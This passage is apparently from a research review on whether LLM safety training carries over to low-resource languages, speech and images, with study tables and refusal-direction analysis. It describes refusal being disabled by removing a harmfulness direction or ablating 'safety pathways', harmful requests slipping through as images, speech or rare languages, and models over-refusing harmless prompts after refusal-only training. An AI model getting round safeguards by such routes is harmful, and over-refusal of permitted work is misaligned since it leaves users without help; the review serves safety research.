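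### Conflicting results from four African languages

Oppong and colleagues report the most pessimistic measurements. In Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, the retained share of the English direction was mostly under 10%. A share of zero or less means that harmful prompts scored no higher on average than harmless ones along that direction. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct retained −1% in Swahili, but Aziz and colleagues found separation far above chance in the same language and model, at almost the same layer.

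The choice of harmless prompts may explain the conflict. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same prompts in every language. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless prompts from a prompt-safety dataset for English, a collection of English–Twi translations for Twi, and multilingual instruction sets for the other languages. The difference between harmful and harmless averages in Hausa or Twi therefore also reflects how those datasets differ in topic and style. It could point in a different direction from the English one even if the model represented harm identically in both languages.

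Oppong and colleagues lean towards the view that the models encode the harm but don't connect it to refusal. Part of their evidence is that literal and culturally adapted versions of the harmful prompts gave almost parallel directions within each language. But both directions are measured from the same average over harmless prompts, which would make them similar anyway. They also cite a Swahili answer in which Mistral agreed to find a buyer for stolen goods as a sign that it understood the request, but in their note beside the example, they mention only "limited understanding". The low retained shares could therefore mean either that the models miss the harm or that they see it and fail to refuse. The study's evidence on behaviour is clearer. Across the four languages, the models gave standard refusal phrases a combined probability of only about 1%.

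Training a harm classifier on more languages did not improve it on average, which suggests that the problem is not too few training languages. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, compared harm classifiers trained on English activations with ones trained on ten languages, including Swahili, Zulu and Yoruba. Across four families of models, the extra languages lowered the average AUC by 0.006. The AUC rose in 19 of 40 combinations of model and language and fell in 21.

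This is weak evidence about rare languages, because the test prompts mixed English with the target language and the classifiers were near chance throughout. Even on the English prompts, the English-trained classifiers had AUCs of only 0.47 to 0.58. Adding languages did not fix classifiers that already failed in English, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it would help a classifier that worked in English.

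### Do the internal measures change abruptly?

The large fall in AUC with hard negatives looks like a threshold between medium-resource and low-resource languages partly because AUC can't exceed 1. This limit squeezes the scores of well-resourced languages together, just as a refusal rate near 100% does. In Qwen, the average AUC goes from 0.982 in the high tier to 0.958 in the medium tier and 0.713 in the low tier, so the second drop is about ten times the first. Converted into the distance between bell curves, the averages are 3.1, 2.5 and 0.8 standard deviations, and the second drop is 2.8 times the first. That is close to the ratio for refusal behaviour across resource tiers.

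The individual languages don't show an obvious break either. The distance is 2.1 in Hindi, 1.1 in Telugu and Swahili, and 0.2 in Amharic, so the gap between the medium and low tiers is about as wide as the gap within the low tier. These figures would suggest a steady decline if Qwen saw ten times less Telugu than Hindi and ten times less Amharic than Telugu, but a steep one if it saw similar amounts of all three. Balani and Panda don't estimate the amounts.

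*Minionese* claims a "threshold effect", based on a sharp change in behaviour between its second and third resource tiers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of test conditions in which the model mostly refused fell from 75% to 31%. However, these figures combine plain translations with prompts disguised in other ways, such as being written in a different alphabet. The third tier also includes languages with very different results. When harmful prompts were plainly translated, models almost never refused them in Swahili in some tests, while Llama refused 85% of them in Hindi. An average over such different languages can drop suddenly even if no particular amount of data is critical.

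The same study found a more gradual change inside the models. It measured the angle between the set of directions that represent harm in each language and the corresponding English set. The angle was 40 to 65 degrees in the best-resourced tier and grew with each lower tier, reaching 85 to 90 degrees in the lowest, about what unrelated directions would give. The closest thing to an abrupt internal change was in AUC, which was at least 0.85 in every third-tier language but fell towards chance in Yoruba and Zulu. *Minionese* does not report how much text in either language the models were trained on, so this fall could occur over a small or a very large difference in data.

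## How many safety examples in the target language are needed?

The number of safety examples needed in the target language probably depends on how much of that language the model learned in pretraining. In languages with a fair amount of text, English examples alone often bring most of the improvement. In rarer languages, examples in the language itself seem to matter more, though they don't always work. Researchers have mostly compared a few training sets that differ in several ways at once, so no one has yet fully measured how safety changes with the number of examples in a low-resource language.

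### A precedent from ordinary instruction tuning

Researchers first asked this question about instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests in general. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages, on 4,640 instructions with answers. They kept the total fixed and divided a share of the examples evenly among 12 languages, including English, using translations for the other 11. The remaining examples were all in English. They tested a share of 1%, then shares from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points. At 1%, only 40 examples were in languages other than English, fewer than four per language.

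A larger PaLM 2 model compared the answers with those of a model trained on the whole set in the language being tested. A score of 50% meant the two were equally good. The 40 examples greatly improved the answers in the other languages, and replacing more of the English examples helped much less. A model trained on equal shares of all 12 languages, with fewer than 400 examples per language, matched or beat the single-language models in 8 of them.

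In a second experiment, Shaham and colleagues trained on only six of the languages. Making 1% of the examples non-English also improved performance in the six languages left out of training. In a third experiment, they added one language at a time while keeping the number of examples fixed. Scores in unseen languages rose until the training set had three or four languages, then levelled off near 50%.

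The curve for the number of examples therefore starts to flatten at or below 40. Nothing between 0 and 40 was tested, so the rise before that could be a step or a steep slope. The curve for the number of languages seems to approach a ceiling more gradually. PaLM 2 was also an easy case, because it already replied in the user's language after English-only training and all 12 languages were among the 50 most common in its pretraining text.

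Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, fine-tuned models pretrained mostly on English, chiefly Llama 2 7B. They kept the training set at 3,200 conversations and replaced 200 English ones with 200 in Spanish, then another 200 with Russian, then did the same with German, Chinese and French in turn. A model judge rated how helpful the answers were on a six-point scale. In languages with a medium or large amount of pretraining text, ratings rose sharply when Spanish was added and levelled off at three training languages, whether or not the tested language was one of them.

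Each step added both a new language and 200 more non-English examples, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The scoring may also have made the rise steeper. An answer in the wrong language automatically got the lowest rating, and Llama 2 often replied in the wrong language after English-only training. Learning to reply in the user's language would raise many ratings at once, even if the answers were hardly better otherwise.

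Ratings for Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, however, stayed low in every mixture, and the answers were mostly nonsense that looked convincing at first. The languages that did improve had an estimated 0.2 to 3.4 billion tokens each in Llama 2's pretraining data, but Meta gave no figures for these three. A few examples may stop helping below some threshold under 200 million tokens, or their benefit may decline gradually over a range that the tested languages don't cover.

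### When safety training barely helped

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, found a similar limit for safety. They translated the same safety training examples into five high-resource languages and five low-resource languages (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). They then trained Llama 2 7B on all ten together, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RLHF. For comparison, they tested Meta's chat version of the model. The table shows what share of the answers relevant to the request were harmful.

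| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning in ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| The same, followed by RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate by 20 points in the high-resource languages and by about 10 in the low-resource ones. Training on one low-resource language alone did not help. However, these figures are based on a minority of the answers. Even after fine-tuning, only 37.8% of answers in the high-resource languages and 28.2% in the low-resource ones were relevant, and the rest were neither refusals nor harmful help.

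RLHF undid much of the improvement, and the reward model is a likely reason. On pairs of answers in the low-resource languages, it scored the safer answer higher 49.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. If a reward model is as likely to score a scam message in Hausa above a refusal as below it, reinforcement learning can't learn anything useful from its scores, however many Hausa prompts it uses. Adding a type of training data meant to strengthen the reward model raised its accuracy only to 49.9%. The reward model was also weak in the high-resource languages, with 63.3% accuracy, and RLHF made the fine-tuned model less safe there too.

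Shen and colleagues attribute the higher harmful rate in low-resource languages to pretraining. The model had the same safety examples in every language, so an imbalance in the safety data can't explain the gap. They also repeated the supervised fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than the ordinary model's in both low-resource languages (68.2% compared with 70.6%) and high-resource languages (55.0% compared with 57.4%). More text seems to have helped both groups slightly, which is weak evidence that a shortage of text caused the gap between them.

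### Restoring refusal in twelve European languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) trained newer models, modified versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Another developer had largely disabled the models' ability to refuse by removing the "refusal direction", the paper's name for the harmfulness direction. The training data, from the RefusEU dataset, has 2,889 harmful prompts in each of 12 European languages, each with a preferred refusal and a rejected compliant answer. The researchers used DPO to train each model on four selections of these pairs.

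They class Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource, although all six have far more text than Hausa or Yoruba. The table gives the average unsafe-answer rate in these six languages.

| Training data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.8% | 5.2% |
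| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

English pairs alone removed most of the unsafe answers. For the larger model, adding examples in the other languages seems to have helped a lot more, especially in Slovenian, where the rate of unsafe answers was 19.8% with English training and 1.5% with all twelve languages. But the twelve-language set is twelve times as large, and the models went through every set three times, so they received about twelve times as many updates. Training on 2,889 pairs divided among the twelve languages, about 240 each, would have separated the effect of more languages from the effect of more examples.

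The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, did worse with all twelve languages than with English alone. Averaged over all languages, its unsafe-answer rate was 3.5% with the full set, the highest of the four, and 2.5% with English alone. These figures come from the paper's table and contradict its text, which says that the twelve-language set gave the lowest rates for both models.

English training may have seemed to work so well for the smaller model because the model often didn't answer in the language of the prompt. After that training, it did so for only about half of the prompts in the six languages, and for fewer than a quarter of those in Slovak. The larger model almost always replied in the right language. If the smaller model was switching to a language in which it refused more reliably, its low unsafe-answer rate would overstate how well refusal had transferred.

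It also became less useful. On ordinary tasks in the six languages, such as rephrasing a sentence, a model judge scored the correctness of its answers at 1.1 on a scale of 1 to 5, down from 2.1 before the English training.

In further experiments, Krasnodębska and colleagues held the amount of data fixed, training the smaller model on the 2,889 pairs of one language at a time and testing it in all twelve. In 7 of the 11 languages other than English, training on English gave fewer unsafe answers than training on the same number of pairs in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the unsafe rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training.

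Transfer in the opposite direction was much weaker. The unsafe-answer rate, averaged over the languages not used in training, was 2.7% after training on English and 22% after training on Latvian. In English, 35% of answers were unsafe after training on Latvian. The quality of the pairs might have contributed, since a reviewer judged only 63 of 100 rejected Latvian answers to be dangerous, compared with 93 in English. But the figure for French was also 63, and French training transferred nearly as well as English. The number of examples a target needs therefore depends heavily on the language they are written in.

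These models may also have needed fewer examples than a model that had never learned to refuse. Removing one direction disables refusal but leaves in place most of what the model learned in safety training, so a small amount of new training might be enough to restore refusal. The experiments don't include a model that had only been pretrained.

### A curve for Arabic refusals

RefusEU contains only harmful prompts, so training on it never rewards a model for answering harmless ones. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) measured the effects of this kind of training by fine-tuning five models only on refusals in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. They tested the models at intervals on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts written by people. Each training step used 32 examples, so the number of refusals a model had been trained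 on is 32 times the number of steps. The table shows refusal rates for two of the models.

| Refusals seen | Llama-3-8B, harmful | Llama-3-8B, harmless | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful | Qwen2.5-7B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.9% | 10.4% | 70.0% | 8.2% |
| 160 | 92.7% | 26.5% | 74.2% | 9.4% |
| 320 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 18.4% |
| 480 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 38.6% |
| 640 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 65.6% |
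| 960 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 85.4% |
| 3,200 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.9% |

The same data can change behaviour abruptly or gradually, depending on the model. As the number of examples rose from 160 to 320, Llama went from refusing about a quarter of harmless prompts to refusing all of them. The two Arabic-centred models in the study, ALLaM and Fanar, changed just as quickly, while Qwen and its 3-billion-parameter version changed gradually.

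The percentage scale doesn't fully explain Llama's jump. Under the cutoff model used earlier, Llama's average score for harmless prompts rose by 0.6 standard deviations over the first 160 examples and by at least 3.9 over the next 160. The training schedule contributed, because the learning rate was still building up during the first five steps. If it rose evenly from zero, the second five steps had about two and a half times as much total learning rate as the first five, but the score rose at least six times as much. Checkpoints at every step between the fifth and the tenth would show whether the change was a true jump.

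The same calculation suggests that the Arabic refusals made Qwen more likely to refuse any prompt, without making it much better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Over the first 640 refusals, its average score for harmless prompts rose by 1.8 standard deviations relative to the cutoff, while the distance between the harmful and harmless averages stayed at about 1.9 to 2.3.

Mixing in helpful answers to harmless prompts stopped the collapse. When only 5% of the training examples were refusals, Qwen refused 92.0% of harmful prompts and 18.8% of harmless ones. These rates were almost the same as after 320 refusals with no helpful answers, so for Qwen the mixture did little more than keep the cutoff for refusing from moving too far. The helpful answers made more difference for Fanar. With its best mixture, it refused 90.0% of harmful prompts and 14.0% of harmless ones, compared with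 87.5% and 46.3% after training on 160 refusals alone.

Zbib and colleagues also saved checkpoints during training on a mixture with 30% refusals. At the first checkpoint, after 1,600 examples including about 480 refusals, the five models refused between 86.5% and 98.2% of harmful prompts. At later checkpoints, the rate rose in some models and fell in others. A few hundred Arabic refusals therefore brought most of the available gain, much as a few hundred English refusals do in English. But all five models could refuse in Arabic from the start, so these results provide little evidence about how many examples a model needs in a language in which it almost never refuses.

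The training transferred only partly to Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals. Qwen's refusal rate for harmful Arabizi prompts rose from 30.0% to 43.3% after training on the best mixtures, and Fanar's rose from 43.8% to 53.3%. No model reached 90%. The judge was less accurate on Arabizi, where it agreed with human raters on 77.5% of answers. Still, the results suggest that examples in one script may not be enough for another script of the same language.

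### Languages left out of the training set

Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on far more languages, and their data included harmless prompts from the start. They used their template method to turn 2,000 harmful English prompts into variants in 44 languages. The full training set has about 208,000 refusals, 201,000 answers to harmless prompts and 1.85 million general instructions with answers. If the refusals were spread evenly, each language would have about 4,700.

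They trained Apertus-8B on the whole set, and Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B on a sample of 400,000 rows, which probably contained fewer than a thousand refusals per language. DPO followed, using pairs of the models' own answers. The researchers then tested the models in 59 languages besides English, 16 of which were absent from the safety training. These are the average unsafe-answer rates:

| Model | 43 trained languages, before | After | 16 untrained languages, before | After |
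|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |

The models needed no safety examples in most of the untrained languages. Many of these languages have close relatives in the training set. For instance, Bosnian is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, and Galician to Portuguese.

Apertus's unsafe-answer rate fell less than average in Hausa (from 11.1% to 6.9%) and Zulu (from 12.4% to 9.7%), the only two African languages among the 16.

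In the other 14 untrained languages, the rate after training was at most 2.1%. Apertus was trained on safety examples in three other African languages, and its rate fell much more in those, from 31.8% to 1.3% in Amharic, from 26.7% to 1.2% in Yoruba and from 13.9% to 1.4% in Swahili. This is the best sign in these experiments that examples in the language itself matter more when the language is rare. The contrast is weaker in Llama, whose rates after training were 3.6% in Hausa, 6.4% in Zulu and between 2.4% and 3.6% in the three trained languages.

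Safety training in low-resource languages hardly worked on Llama 2, but the gains in Amharic and Yoruba are also evidence that this result doesn't apply to all models. Apertus is newer and was designed to be multilingual, so it was probably trained on more text in these languages. Still, examples in the target language can fail to make a model safer. Olmo's unsafe-answer rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after training that included Amharic, and the model refused no harmless Amharic prompts. It may have learned to write usable Amharic without learning to refuse in it. Some of Olmo's results are based on fewer than 30 scored answers, so the rise could also be partly due to chance.

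The change in over-refusal varied by language. After training, Apertus refused 27.3% of harmless prompts in Yoruba, up from none, but refused none in Hausa and Zulu. Olmo's average over-refusal rate outside English rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Neuwinger and colleagues did not vary the number of examples per language, so they can't tell how many of the 4,700 refusals were necessary.

### Doing without safe answers in the target language

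How few examples could be enough depends on what they have to teach. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two examples of each kind often helped to reset a classifier's cutoff, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless Swahili prompts form two bell curves of equal width, and a researcher puts the cutoff halfway between the two averages, estimated from *n* prompts of each kind. The typical error in the cutoff, in standard deviations, is:

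$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2n}}$$

With 2 prompts of each kind the error is 0.5, and with 32 it is 0.125. Finding the harmfulness direction itself takes far more data. If activations vary equally and independently in *D* dimensions, and the two averages lie *d* standard deviations apart, the cosine similarity between the estimated direction and the true one is roughly:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{2D}{n d^2}}}$$

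With 4,000 dimensions and a distance of 3, the similarity is about 0.19 for 32 prompts of each kind, 0.73 for 1,000 and 0.90 for 4,000. Real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others, so the true numbers would differ. But under both formulas, results improve smoothly as *n* grows, with no threshold. A model that already uses the same harmfulness direction for English and Swahili might need a few dozen examples, while one that has to learn a new direction might need thousands.

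Some methods use the model's behaviour in English instead of answers in the target language. Bu and colleagues cut unsafe answers in Swahili to 7.2% without using any safe answers in Swahili, by training a model to represent translations of the same prompt similarly. The number of safe answers needed can therefore be zero, although this method still needed Swahili prompts. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, can likewise use the model's refusal of an English request to train it on the same request in Swahili. According to *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), existing methods of this kind still generally need many high-quality responses and separate training for each target language.

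Miao and colleagues instead change only the small part of a model that seems to produce refusals. They look for neurons that contribute strongly to refusing harmful prompts but not to answering harmless ones. They then link neurons in neighbouring layers if they tend to be active together on harmful prompts, or if changing one noticeably changes the other. They call the resulting chains "safety pathways" and those that English and another language have in common "shared pathways".

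Replacing the activations along the shared safety pathways with their average values for harmless prompts raised the unsafe-answer rate outside English from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen3-8B. Doing the same to random pathways in Llama-3.1-8B left the rate at 31.2%. In Qwen3-8B, disabling all of a language's safety pathways had a smaller effect (82.7%) than disabling only the shared ones, so the effects of individual pathways don't simply add up.

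The researchers then fine-tuned only the pathways, less than 1% of the model's parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, unsafe answers on one set of harmful prompts fell from 20.3% to 4.1% in Bengali and from 14.6% to 2.9% in Swahili. With ordinary DPO, the rates were 23.8% and 13.3%. Examples may therefore reduce unsafe answers more when training changes only the weights most involved in refusal. But the method still needs data in the target language, because finding the pathways took 802 harmful prompts with refusals in each language. Repeating the search with 400, 200 and 100 prompts would show how many it needs.

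## Does safety training on text carry over to images and speech?

Safety training on text carries over well to spoken requests in some recent models, which seem to handle a harmful request much the same way whether it is spoken or written. Transfer to images is weaker and less consistent. Text-only training protected a model against harmful images in some experiments and barely helped in others, even with the same model.

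### How images and sound enter a language model

A model that accepts images usually has three parts. An encoder, a network that developers normally train beforehand, turns the image into a list of vectors. A projector, often a very small network, converts these into vectors of the kind the language model uses for tokens. The language model then reads them alongside the vectors for the user's words. In slightly simplified notation from Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, the answer is:

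$$y = L\big(e_T,\ P(V(x_I))\big)$$

Here *x_I* is the image, *V* the encoder, *P* the projector, *e_T* the vectors for the text and *L* the language model. Speech works the same way, with an audio encoder in place of the image encoder.

Developers typically begin by training the projector on images with captions, while the encoder and the language model stay fixed. The loss is low whenever the language model assigns a high probability to the right caption, so the image vectors don't have to resemble the vectors for the same content in words. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) found in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* that image vectors in a version of the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from each other. A picture of the bank-password request could therefore produce activations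 unlike any that occurred during safety fine-tuning on text.

Developers usually fine-tune the language model itself on questions about images, and this later training can weaken its refusals. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with Vicuna, the language model inside it, on text prompts without images. Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, and LLaVA failed to refuse 26.5%. When the researchers removed harmful examples from LLaVA's training data and retrained it, the rate was still 22.5%. Some failures on images may therefore come from weakened refusals rather than poor transfer, so a fair test has to compare a model's safety on images with the same model's safety on text.

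### Spoken requests

The newest evidence on speech is *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026). Foo and Lee tested six models on 588 harmful prompts and 588 harmless ones on the same subjects, all read out by a computer voice. One model refused almost nothing, and the other five refused between 60% and 100% of the harmful prompts.

To find out which part of a model its refusals depend on, they removed the harmfulness direction at one place at a time and measured the change in a refusal margin:

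$$G = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t}$$

In this formula, *z_t* is the model's score for token *t* as the first token of its answer. *R* is a set of tokens that often open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and *C* is a set of tokens that often open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". For harmful speech in Qwen2.5-Omni, the average margin was 6.85, which makes a refusal opening about 940 times as likely as a compliant one. Removing the direction in layer 16 of the language model lowered the margin to −0.25, which makes a compliant opening slightly more likely than a refusal. Removing the corresponding direction at the projector changed the margin by about 0.01.

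In Qwen2.5-Omni, a direction computed from written prompts had 99% as much effect on spoken prompts as one computed from speech, so refusal of spoken requests seems to rely on much the same activations as refusal of written ones. The test was easy, though, because every main clip was a clear reading of a written prompt, and the model may have been transcribing the speech internally. The effect at layer 16 was also only a quarter as large when the harmless prompts had more natural wording. And the margin doesn't always determine the answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of those of another model, DeSTA2.5.

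The parts of a model that process audio still affect how well safety training carries over to speech. Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 are both built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model, but Qwen2.5-Omni refused all the harmful spoken requests and Audio Flamingo 3 refused only 68%. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that the two models also differed after fine-tuning on the same harmless questions in written or spoken form. Fine-tuning on a quarter of the data lowered Audio Flamingo 3's unsafe-answer rate from 7.7% to 2.1% if the questions were text, but raised it to 20.2% if they were audio. In Qwen2.5-Omni, text did more damage than audio, with unsafe-answer rates of 16.4% and 9.4%.

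According to the paper, Audio Flamingo 3's projector maps audio into a narrow region far from the text on which the model learned to refuse, while Qwen2.5-Omni keeps audio and text close together. This would explain the difference in refusal rates, but the two models' joint training on text and audio also differed, so the encoder and projector may not be the only cause.

Safety training transfers much less well to speech when the words are harmless and the risk comes from the speaker's voice or the background sound. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models refused the same harmful requests about equally often in text and in speech. The researchers then tested requests that are risky only in context, such as a child's voice asking how to replace a ceiling light bulb. Models often answered as if an adult had asked, even though the researchers had reminded them in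 the instructions that the speaker's voice and the background might matter.

The strongest models could usually tell that the speaker was a child when asked directly, and they responded appropriately if the prompt said so in writing. But they didn't adjust their responses when the only cue was in the speech. Models seem to fail in a similar way in some rare languages.

Tone of voice can also affect the response to openly harmful words. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) varied the emotion and its intensity while keeping the words and speaker the same, and some combinations produced far more unsafe answers than others. A model can therefore answer the same request safely in one recording and unsafely in another, so tests that use a single clear voice, as Foo and Lee mainly did, may overstate how well refusal transfers.

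### Harmful pictures

Recent models seldom refuse requests involving harmful images or video. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) asked five models to caption 5,000 unsafe images, and none refused more than 22.9% of them. This is a strict test, because describing a violent picture isn't always harmful. But the four models that accept video also refused only 4.7% to 28.8% of requests that paired an unsafe video with an innocent-looking prompt.

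The researchers then looked for a usable safety signal inside the models. They computed a harmfulness direction from text alone and measured where images fell along it. Safe and unsafe images got nearly the same scores. In Gemma 3, both scored well towards the refusal end, yet the model refused only 0.1% of the safe images. It would have refused far more if it applied one fixed cutoff to this score for both text and images. Images evidently shift the activations so that the same score means something different for an image than for text.

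D'Incà and colleagues estimated this shift by showing each model randomly coloured images with no content and averaging the activations. When they subtracted that average, unsafe images moved towards refused text prompts and safe images towards answered ones. They built a system that pushes the model towards refusal only if an image's corrected score is positive. The table shows refusal rates before and after.

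| Model | Unsafe images, before | After | Safe images, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The correction used no harmful images, so these models must already have represented something that separates unsafe images from safe ones. The method needs the subtraction, because without it the system made Molmo2 refuse 99.2% of safe images as well as 97.1% of unsafe ones. The method also lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning about images from 50.8% to 38.2%.

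The researchers varied the strength of the push in an earlier version without the subtraction. Refusal of unsafe images rose with strength, but so did over-refusal in Qwen3-VL and InternVL, and Gemma became less safe again at high strength. These results measure the effect of the push's strength, not the effect of the amount of training data or the similarity between images and text.

### Bringing images closer to text

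In 2024, *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* proposed that adding an image moves a prompt's representation away from the region where the language model learned to be safe. Its method, CMRM, moves the representation back while the model is running, and it recovered much of the lost safety without further training.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the size of the gap between a model's image and text tokens predicts its safety. They measured how differently the two kinds of token are distributed in each layer and combined the differences into one number. Across a handful of models, this number had a correlation of 0.71 with the rate of unsafe answers. That is too few models to show whether safety changes gradually or at a threshold, and the models differ in their training data as well as in the gap.

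The researchers also reduced the gap directly, by adding a second term to the loss for training the projector:

$$L_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert v_a - t_b\rVert^2$$

The *v* terms are the vectors for an image's *m* tokens, and the *t* terms are the vectors for the *n* tokens of its text. The loss is smallest when every image vector is close to every text vector. This method, called ReGap, uses no safety examples.

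In LLaVA-1.5-7B, ReGap lowered the average unsafe-answer rate over seven tests from 50.4% to 44.8%. Vicuna's rate on the text alone was 12.4%, so ReGap closed only about 15% of the difference. The rate fell from 68.3% to 52.0% on harmful prompts with matching photographs from the web, but only from 59.0% to 58.8% on FigStep, a set of images that show a harmful request as a written list. In two other models, the average rate fell more, by 9 and 24 points.

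Replacing LLaVA's image encoder with SimCLIP, which represents an image and a deliberately distorted copy of it similarly, helped about as much as ReGap, lowering the average to 44.2%. Using both lowered it to 33.5%, a larger fall than the sum of their separate effects. The difference between the combined and separate effects was largest on FigStep, where ReGap alone improved the result by 0.2 points, SimCLIP alone by 2.2, and the two together by 15.0.

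All four FigStep rates lie between 44% and 59%, far enough from 0% and 100% that a ceiling effect can't explain the difference. Representations may have to improve by a certain amount before refusal rates begin to change. But this result comes from a single combination of two methods, which may correct different faults. ReGap with a second encoder gave a similar result on FigStep, while ReGap with CMRM left the rate slightly higher than at the start.

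A better test would vary the weight of the added loss and measure both the remaining gap and refusal at each level. Yang and colleagues came closest to this when they applied the loss to random subsets of LLaVA's 576 image tokens. Safety fell as they used fewer tokens, which suggests a graded effect but doesn't show how refusal depends on the size of the gap.

### How many image examples are enough?

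In 2024, Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, the first safety dataset for fine-tuning models on images. It has 2,000 images and about 3,000 instructions with answers. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 87.5% of harmful instructions about safe images, 72.6% of prompts with harmful images and 90.4% of FigStep prompts. After fine-tuning on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples, it answered less than 1% of each.

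The model needed the ordinary examples to keep answering safe prompts. When trained on VLGuard alone, it answered only 41.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 80.8% when the training included ordinary examples. When the researchers removed all privacy-related images from a 500-image training set, the model still refused every harmful privacy image in the test, so the training carried over to at least one kind of harm it hadn't covered.

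Zong and colleagues varied the number of safety examples from 100 to 2,000 while holding the ordinary data fixed. A small number was enough for plain harmful requests. Resistance to a jailbreak that told the model how to begin its answer kept improving as they added more examples. Both tests used text prompts, so they don't show how many examples are needed for safety on images.

The clearest evidence of how safety changes with the amount of image data is in Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), *SPA-VL*. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on between 100 and about 90,000 examples, each with an image, a question, a better answer and a worse one. They used DPO in one set of runs and PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, in the other. The table gives unsafe-answer rates on HarmEval, which has 265 questions about images, and on AdvBench, which has only text.

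| Image examples | HarmEval, DPO | HarmEval, PPO | AdvBench, DPO | AdvBench, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.2% | 44.2% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 43.4% | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| 1,000 | 26.0% | 41.9% | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| 5,000 | 1.9% | 10.2% | 10.0% | 36.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 90,000 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Under the cutoff model used earlier, the HarmEval rates for DPO imply that the effect of each example was largest at the start and then declined, with no threshold. By this estimate, the average score moved by about 0.5 standard deviations per thousand examples up to 1,000, 0.4 per thousand from there to 5,000, and 0.1 per thousand from 5,000 to 10,000. The results look like a plateau followed by a collapse between 1,000 and 5,000 examples when plotted on a logarithmic axis, which compresses the range beyond 1,000,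 where most of the training data lies.

With PPO, by contrast, the first 1,000 examples changed almost nothing, and the next 4,000 had a large effect. The model may need more than 1,000 examples before its behavior changes much, or the 1,000-example run may have been too short. Each run went through its data only once, with eight examples per update, so 1,000 examples gave just 125 updates. Repeating the 1,000 examples five times would show whether the model needed more data or only more training. Runs at 2,000 and 3,000 examples would show how suddenly the effect appears.

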